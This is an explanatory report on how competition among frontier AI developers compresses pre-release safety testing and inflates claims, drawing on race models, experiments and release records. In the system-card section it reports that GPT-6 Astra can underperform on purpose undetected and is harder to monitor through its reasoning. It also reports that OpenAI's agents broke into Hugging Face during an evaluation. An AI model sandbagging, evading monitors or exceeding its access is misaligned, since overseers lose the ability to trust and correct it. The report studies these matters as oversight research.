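# How competition between AI developers shortens safety testing and encourages overstated claims

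## What is racing between AI developers, and what do they report about their systems?

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. These companies compete for customers, investors, staff and prestige. Race dynamics arise when each developer moves faster, or takes more risk, because it expects its rivals to do so. A developer may act on this expectation even when it is wrong.

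Critics of the industry worry that a developer in a hurry may spend less time testing a model before releasing it. They also worry that a developer that needs money, attention or goodwill may describe its model, or its care in building it, more favourably than its evidence allows. Some people who run these companies concede that competition can do harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and so make the risks of AI more acute.

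### Companies and states

In the commercial race, AI companies compete for sales, capital and talent. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest example. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), a group of researchers left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, fearing that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic launched its first Claude model in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the two companies have been closely matched since.

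Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, are in a different race, for economic and military power. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Companies cite this race as a reason not to stop. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic made the same case in a policy paper about the year 2028, whose summary begins with the claim that democracies must lead in AI.

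Competition among American companies and competition with China are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. If every American company agreed to test for an extra three months, none would lose ground to another American company, but all of them might lose ground to Chinese ones. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists domestic and global competition as separate obstacles to a slowdown. The argument that slowing down would help China is also convenient for any company that wants fewer rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of that argument's history to a national commission that warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for Chinese progress in AI, and whose members included many industry insiders. The argument may still be true, but the companies' interest in it is a reason to ask for figures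 on how close China is.

Concern about describing AI development as a race predates ChatGPT. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that the language of a race is risky even if nobody is racing yet. If governments and companies believe the winner will gain a lasting advantage, they have a motive to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict between states rises. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI development in terms that favour cooperation. Other scholars had by then begun to build formal models of such races.

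### How close the race is, and what it is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 seventeen models held first place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

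These numbers make the race look somewhat closer than it was. Epoch AI treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and it acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer under a stricter rule. It also counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI itself led for at least 194 days in a row, much longer than "a new leader every seven weeks" suggests.

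Still, a few weeks matter. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI reported that he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in making the delay look large, but independent figures are roughly in line with his. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Companies also release new models frequently. NDTV cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 launches by ten Chinese companies in September 2026 alone, and puts the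 American total for that month at 10 to 12 or more, though the American figure includes variants and minor updates.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.31 billion in the largest initial public offering to date. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) puts the company's value at the offer price at about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar securities, and $1.1 trillion without them. A private sale of shares was worth another $26 billion. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, $10 billion more than a month earlier. The company has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power, about eleven times that annual revenue. Bills of this size come due whether or not the next model is ready, and a company can hardly pay them without rapid growth.

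OpenAI, which has not yet listed, is under similar pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that both companies must keep offering better models to justify their valuations. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Some of the insiders she spoke to doubt that anyone can reconcile such incentives with safety. Their doubt is a prediction, and sums this large give developers a motive to rush but don't show that any of them did. Following one model from training to launch helps show where rushing could occur.

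### From training to launch: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company trained it on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. During training, a model first learns from a huge body of data and later goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

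Internal testing comes next, and in practice overlaps with training. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause, or help someone cause, serious harm, and whether its safeguards hold. The results of both depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test and sets its number of attempts. They also depend on elicitation, the slow work of getting a model to show its full ability. A team that does too little of this work, for example by giving a dangerous model poor tools and a single attempt, may conclude that the model is harmless.

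A test can also overstate a model's skill. If the test questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill.

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it needs no step-by-step human help to discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn those flaws into working attacks. On August 7, OpenAI announced that, after early tests, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that the company then halted internal work on Astra that fell short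 of stricter security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its new safeguards both to this finding and to a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

A model can do damage before customers use it, because the developer's own staff use it first. OpenAI therefore required Astra to pass tests of its alignment, meaning how closely it acts as people intend, before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

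A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models. OpenAI planned to have government bodies and independent safety organisations examine Astra before it granted wider access, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over ‘Critical’ Cyber Capabilities*. It also worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, on Astra's resistance to malicious instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI describes this work as a collaboration, which is less independent than an outsider testing the model alone and choosing what to publish.

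The developer then decides whether to release the model, and it can do so in stages. OpenAI first gave a limited set of organisations access to GPT-6 Astra, promised access to paying subscribers within days, and reserved the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers. It had earlier slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch came 27 days after the August 7 announcement. Some of the testing took place before that interval, so it doesn't show how long testing lasted, but it is more than half as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index.

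On launch day a developer typically publishes two kinds of text, one of which is the announcement. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called its model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world and reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles), and 100% on ExploitBench. The ARC-AGI-3 score measures the model together with the outside tools and agent software it used. OpenAI also claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

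The other text is the system card, also called a model card, in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements such as stronger resistance to attempts to get round the model's refusals. It also reports unfavourable results, which suggests that OpenAI is not trying to hide all of them. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers instructed it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected.

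Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the card's passage on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. After nineteen days, it corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. OpenAI deserves credit for these changes, and nothing in the change log links them to haste. But a reader who relied on the card in the first week had at least one set of wrong numbers and a less complete account of the tests' limits.

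Competitive pressure can shorten the time for tests between the first safety evaluation and the release decision. It can also influence what a developer publishes, including the choice of benchmarks, harness, and older or rival models for comparison, and which results go in the headline or the card. Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the rest. Less testing also makes it easier for a developer to look good while reporting honestly, because a test that nobody had time to run cannot produce an unfavourable result.

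### Who hears the claims, and what they can check

Customers are in the best position to judge a model's everyday usefulness, because they can try it on their own work and switch to a rival if it does poorly. But they can hardly check a cybersecurity score when the developer withholds the relevant functions from them, and no single customer uses a model enough to notice a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

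Investors can read a listed company's accounts and its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Schedules and safety work are harder to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's post on the blog Tech Trenches about Anthropic's six-week delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It adds that Anthropic had listed such a delay in its prospectus as a business risk before presenting it to the public as a safety measure. The developer still believes that the company moved something. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who could in principle confirm such a date.

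Recruits matter because few people have the skills to train these models. Amodei writes that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Candidates can question future colleagues, but they learn how a company really works only after joining. If a reputation for safety attracts staff, a developer has reason both to earn one and to fake one. Faking one by presenting ordinary work or weak measures as progress on safety is called safetywashing.

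Regulators can in principle see the most when the law lets them demand documents or tests. Otherwise, they see only what a developer agrees to show. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told reporters that independent auditing will remain "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments. The press reports fastest but can check the least on launch day. Major outlets covered Astra's launch from advance briefings while OpenAI's product page still returned an error, and their stories reached the other audiences before most people could try the model.

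AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims to investors or customers about a company's use of AI, or about what its AI can do. The practice did not begin with the frontier developers. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that people who debated the ethics of AI tended to assume that the systems worked, while companies and public bodies were using many that did not. Some products attempted impossible tasks, while others had engineering faults, broke down in use, or could do less than their vendors claimed. Many of the examples came from fields such as health care and policing, where the vendor was not trying to build the most capable model. Ordinary sales pressure was enough to produce exaggerated claims in these fields, so the frontier race cannot be the only cause of exaggeration, though it may well make it worse.

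## Why would a developer that values safety still cut it in a race?

A developer that values safety may still cut testing short if it can't count on its rivals to test for longer too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which each company responds sensibly to what it expects of the others, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would like. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time.

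Other researchers have modeled the problem mathematically. In all of their models, competition can lead a careful developer to neglect safety. The models differ on whether more rivals make this worse and whether it helps developers to know how well their rivals are doing.

### Skill, safety and enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described an early and influential model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and some maximum. Each team then chooses how much safety to apply, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety takes time, so a team's speed is its skill minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and the winner's safety alone determines the chance of disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

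A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth between 0 and 1, depending on the enmity between the teams. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to firms and suggests that their enmity may be low because coming first may not be a great advantage, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

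Suppose that two teams know each other's skill, that the leader is 0.3 ahead, and that enmity is 1. The leader would like complete safety. But if it chooses even 0.5, its rival can choose 0.19, finish first, and have a 19% chance of a safe win instead of no chance. The leader can foresee this, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3, the highest at which the rival can't overtake it without going below zero. The chance of disaster is then 70%, even though the leader values safety and has the better team.

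At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. The rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, but would gain nothing by doing so, because it already gets 0.3 from the leader's victory (half of 0.6). In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When the two best teams are tied and there is any enmity, the winner takes no precautions.

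The lead is usually smaller when more teams compete. If skill can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the better of two teams leads by 1/3 on average, while the best of five leads by only 1/6. At an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information raises the risk. These are the average chances of disaster that follow from their rules, with skill again between 0 and 1:

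| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% |

A team that does not know any team's skill, including its own, cannot tell whether the others are close, far ahead or far behind, so a small cut in safety improves its chance of winning only a little. If two teams know that they are almost level, the same cut decides the race. A team that knows only its own skill may find that it is weak and can win only by taking large risks with safety.

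In the last column, however, knowing everyone's skill is less dangerous than knowing only one's own, because a leader that can see its rivals are far behind can be careful without much risk of losing. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds the same ordering in a different model, except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage in performance almost settles who wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which secrecy also does harm in another way: two firms find it harder to keep to a moderate pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

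Openness can therefore do harm by revealing that a race is close, but it can also do good by letting rivals check that each is holding back. Frontier developers publish scores when they launch a model and say much less about the models still in training. They know that the race is close but have little way to check whether their rivals are holding back, which may be the worst combination.

### When hurrying pays

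In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assumed that developers have less foresight than Armstrong's teams, which work out their best move in advance. Their simulated developers race in pairs, and those that earn less tend to copy those that earn more. A safe developer completes one step of work per round, and its precautions slightly reduce what it earns. An unsafe developer skips the precautions, works s times as fast, and takes the whole prize when it races a safe one. However, with probability p, a setback wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned.

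This calculation applies to a short race with a large prize, and its unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds in a safe race. Two safe developers tie, so each earns 0.5 per round. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish s times sooner and escape the setback with probability 1 − p, so each expects 0.5 × s × (1 − p) per round. The pair does better by working safely when p is greater than 1 − 1/s.

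Whether safe work spreads by imitation depends on how a developer does against both kinds of opponent. A safe developer earns 0.5 against a safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. An unsafe developer expects s × (1 − p) against a safe one and half of that against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5 × s × (1 − p). Safe work therefore earns more overall, and prevails on its own, only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

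If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds for p are about 33% and 78%. Between them, the group would do better if everyone worked safely, but it still drifts towards unsafe work. At p = 50%, two safe developers earn 0.5 each and two unsafe ones expect 0.375 each. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one expects 0.75 and leaves its opponent with nothing, so unsafe work earns more whatever the other developer does. Above 67%, a single developer among safe ones no longer gains by turning unsafe, but imitation still favours unsafe work up to 78% because safe developers earn nothing in the races they lose.

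When p is below 33%, both developers do better by hurrying, and Han and colleagues warn that a rule against unsafe work would then reduce welfare, by which they mean the developers' average earnings. They report that the results hold when a setback also hits the other developers, but their model doesn't count losses to the public. If an accident harms bystanders too, safe work becomes the better choice for society at some lower value of p.

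The thresholds also assume that safe developers never have accidents, that an unsafe developer loses everything in a setback, and that the final prize is much larger than what developers earn along the way. The last assumption matters a great deal, because when the race is long enough for those earnings to outweigh the prize, safe developers take over the simulated population even at p = 60%, well inside the range where unsafe developers win a short race.

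Han and colleagues included developers that start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but this form of retaliation did not change the thresholds in the short race. In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, which also slowed the punishers. A real company might do this by reporting a rival's misconduct or refusing to work with it. If the punishment is severe enough to halt both sides, safety prevails throughout the range where it is better for the group. But punishment can also hold back useful work where the risk is low. Rewarding safe rivals, such as by sharing knowledge or staff, avoids that problem in several of the cases the researchers studied.

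### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In their May 2026 working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn asked how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever of them causes it.

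If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they spend more of it on speed. One reason is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins, and with ten firms in the race it probably won't. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

When more than a certain number of firms compete, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, that a catastrophe means a loss of 2 for every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the winner, so a firm with no rivals would not pursue it. But if a rival is going ahead anyway, a firm expects to lose 0.8 by staying out and only 0.5 by joining with an even chance of winning. Joining may also make catastrophe more likely, however. If it raised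 the chance to 55%, the firm would expect to lose 0.875 by joining and should stay out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating the race as a problem of when to invest. The "suicide region" is the paper's term for the conditions under which firms rush ahead at an expected loss.

The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the May paper's three authors work, suggests in its account of the paper that this logic helps explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster while spending billions on development. That may be right, but these leaders may also think that the expected value is positive, at least for their own companies, or that they would be more careful than whoever took their place. Any of these reasons would lead to the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour which ones apply.

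In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, since they need less speed to keep up. But once they have slowed down, the firm could win more easily by speeding up again, so they have reason to ignore a promise that it could quietly drop. Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak commitment by this standard, because nobody outside the company can check the dates. A law, by contrast, binds every firm at once. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules relieve the pressure to keep pace, so a chief executive who asks for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested.

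*The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition between great powers, describes a bargain that needs no outside enforcer. The trailing country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose by breaking it. Rival companies would find such a bargain harder to make because the discoveries they would have to share are their products.

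Governments might instead limit resources such as computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance that it ends in catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources let them spend more on safety, so a cap can make the eventual system more dangerous. When there are so many firms that they race at an expected loss, extra resources raise the danger, so a cap reduces it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. According to the paper, a public AI project that puts safety first could also help, because private firms may respond by being more cautious. To choose between these policies, a government would need to know whether its market has few enough firms for extra resources to improve safety, and nobody has measured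 that.

Models give conflicting results on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached the opposite result a year earlier in a different model (Polborn 2025). In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. Adding a competitor can also reduce the danger in Armstrong's model. At an enmity of 0.1, when teams know only their own skill, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 39.4% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two and can take more precautions. The models therefore give good reason to think that one rival is worse than none, but much weaker reason to think that ten rivals are worse than three.

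### People and language models as players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play for money in a version of Han's race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Of these, 340 finished the task, and the main analysis covers 338, of whom 44% were from South Africa. Each participant played a company racing against one other person.

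In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied then risked losing everything. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had always chosen Unsafe, and proportionally lower for someone who had sometimes chosen Safe.

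When Unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as Safe work, Han's thresholds of 33% and 78% separate the 10%, 60% and 90% groups. The payoffs are consistent with those thresholds. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group, and 7 in the 90% group.

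The players hardly responded to the level of risk. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Players' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, was somewhat less careful than the other two, so the level of risk probably made some difference.

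One reason may be that players could win without being reckless. A single Unsafe choice was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, one Unsafe choice brought a 10% risk of losing everything but raised expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Some Unsafe play therefore made sense at every level of risk.

The clearest influence on a player was the opponent's last move. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about as close as usual, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind is much less certain. After both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out the player's first move.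 Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that the patterns do not establish cause, though their paper's title makes a stronger claim. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. It does show that people in a race often respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which fits the idea that one developer's haste can lead others to rush.

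*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) repeated the game with language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

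These figures should not be read as a ranking of how safe the models are. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested for this, changing the prompt from the most cautious personality to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models also may not have understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not run the full check on the other models.

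They also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither chose it steadily more often as rivals joined. Incentives matter, but so does the character of the player, since players behaved very differently under the same rules. If players reliably copy whatever earns more, the evolutionary model predicts about 99% Unsafe play in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group, and 2% in the 90% group. The human players' rates were far from these figures.

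That is one reason for caution in applying these results to companies. The people in the experiment spent about twenty minutes on it, played against a stranger for a few pounds, and could not talk to each other. A frontier developer has a board, lawyers, a public reputation, and employees who may object or leave. It also has investors who expect growth, and it competes for a prize many orders of magnitude larger. Some of these differences should make a company more careful than the players and others less so, and the experiment does not show which are stronger. Finding out whether developers have in fact cut their testing requires looking at their release records.

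### Does safety really cost speed?

All of these models assume that safety work slows a developer down, but some of it surely helps it compete. An AI system that follows instructions reliably is safer, and customers will pay more for it. The assumption is more plausible for testing before a release. Testing whether a system can help someone build a weapon does little for the ordinary customer, and a developer that waits for the result launches later. Competition might therefore reduce this kind of testing but leave work on reliability alone, or even encourage it.

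The models also make small advantages matter too much. In Han's short race, an unsafe developer that is only slightly faster still takes the whole prize. If unsafe work is 10% faster, the thresholds are 9% and 70%, so the range in which the group drifts the wrong way is wider than when unsafe work is 50% faster. This odd result arises because saving so little time gains the group almost nothing but still wins the individual developer everything. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay, makes a related complaint, blaming unrealistic assumptions for the grim result of a very simple race model, and then builds another model without some of them.

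Leads are short in today's market, and the companies just behind the leader still earn a great deal. This looks more like Han's long race, in which safe developers do well, than a short race for a single prize. But a company that believes AGI is near and the prize decisive has the incentives of a short race. This gives some support to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about describing AI development as a race.

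Customers may also punish accidents by leaving. In the models, this loss can count as a setback, so the more likely it is, the higher p is. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue has much to lose. But customers can punish only the accidents they hear about and can trace to a particular AI model. Harm to people who are not customers may cost the developer little unless a court makes it pay.

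*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes private liability for this reason. It argues that small and large disasters would come from the same failure to make the system behave as intended. A developer cannot know in advance how bad such a failure would be, so the fear of paying for a small disaster may also deter it from risking one so large that nobody could collect damages afterward. This works only if the smaller disasters are likely and costly enough to outweigh the prize for going first.

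## Has the time for testing before release shrunk?

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI spent about six months preparing GPT-4 for release. In the recorded cases since late 2024, outside testers of leading models have mostly had between three working days and three weeks. That is much less time, but the figures cover different kinds of work, and those since late 2024 show no steady trend.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

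OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* claims that the company spent more than six months in between making the model safer and better aligned. The *GPT-4 System Card* says that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to look for dangerous behaviour, and eventually recruited more than 50. It also says that OpenAI took the six months partly because it was concerned that racing could lower safety standards.

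However, OpenAI spent the six months improving the model as well as testing it. In its launch announcement, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, OpenAI described the time as spent "iteratively aligning" the model. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the outside experts and reported that each had tested the model for 10 to 40 hours over several months. If 50 experts did this, they put in between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, at most about one person's working year. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before release, although they had tested similar versions earlier.

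Spreading the work over months still had some value. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) relays a later Financial Times report that testers found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months.

The evidence of haste begins with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024. The Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set the launch date. The story, reprinted in the Sun Journal, relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The tests took one week, according to Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, and a member of the testing team conceded that the timing had been "squeezed".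 Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports the company's reply that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but that nobody had cut corners.

The system card for GPT-4o gives a very different impression. OpenAI reports there that more than 100 outside testers examined successive versions of the model from early March to late June. The two accounts can both be true, because the outside testers looked for many kinds of fault over several months, while OpenAI's staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into a week. But the outside testing continued for about six weeks after the launch, so counting all of March to June as testing before release overestimates its length by more than half.

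### The reports of April 2025

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, has published more than most testers about its working conditions. It had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. METR found that the model did no better than the best public models, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a version saved during development) one week before the model's release.

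Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days, citing eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes one of them as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* reports that another, who was testing OpenAI's o3, blamed demand for the model. A former technical employee said OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the version it released, and called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the final product.

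METR gave part of this account under its own name, which helps because anonymous testers may exaggerate and usually want more time. It had three weeks with an earlier checkpoint of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and as Swan quotes it, METR warned that more thorough work would probably "reveal additional capabilities or risk-relevant observations". In the system card for the two models, OpenAI puts METR's work at 15 days, which agrees with three weeks if the company counted working days. According to the card, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but METR worked on earlier checkpoints, so conditions probably varied a good deal from one tester to another.

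### The stated periods, 2023 to 2026

The most useful collection of such figures is miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen compiled it with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the entries by hand. The table takes most of its figures from this post and the rest directly from developers and testers.

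| Model and release | Outside testers | Stated time before release | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than 50 experts | Several months, at 10 to 40 hours each | Developer and testers |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | More than 100 testers | About ten weeks | Developer |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Tester |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | Tester |
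| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Both |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Both |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Tester |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most | Developer |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Tester |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Developer |
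| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Developer |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Both |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Neither |

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. SecureBio confirms that its own dates for GPT-5.5 were April 2 to 9.

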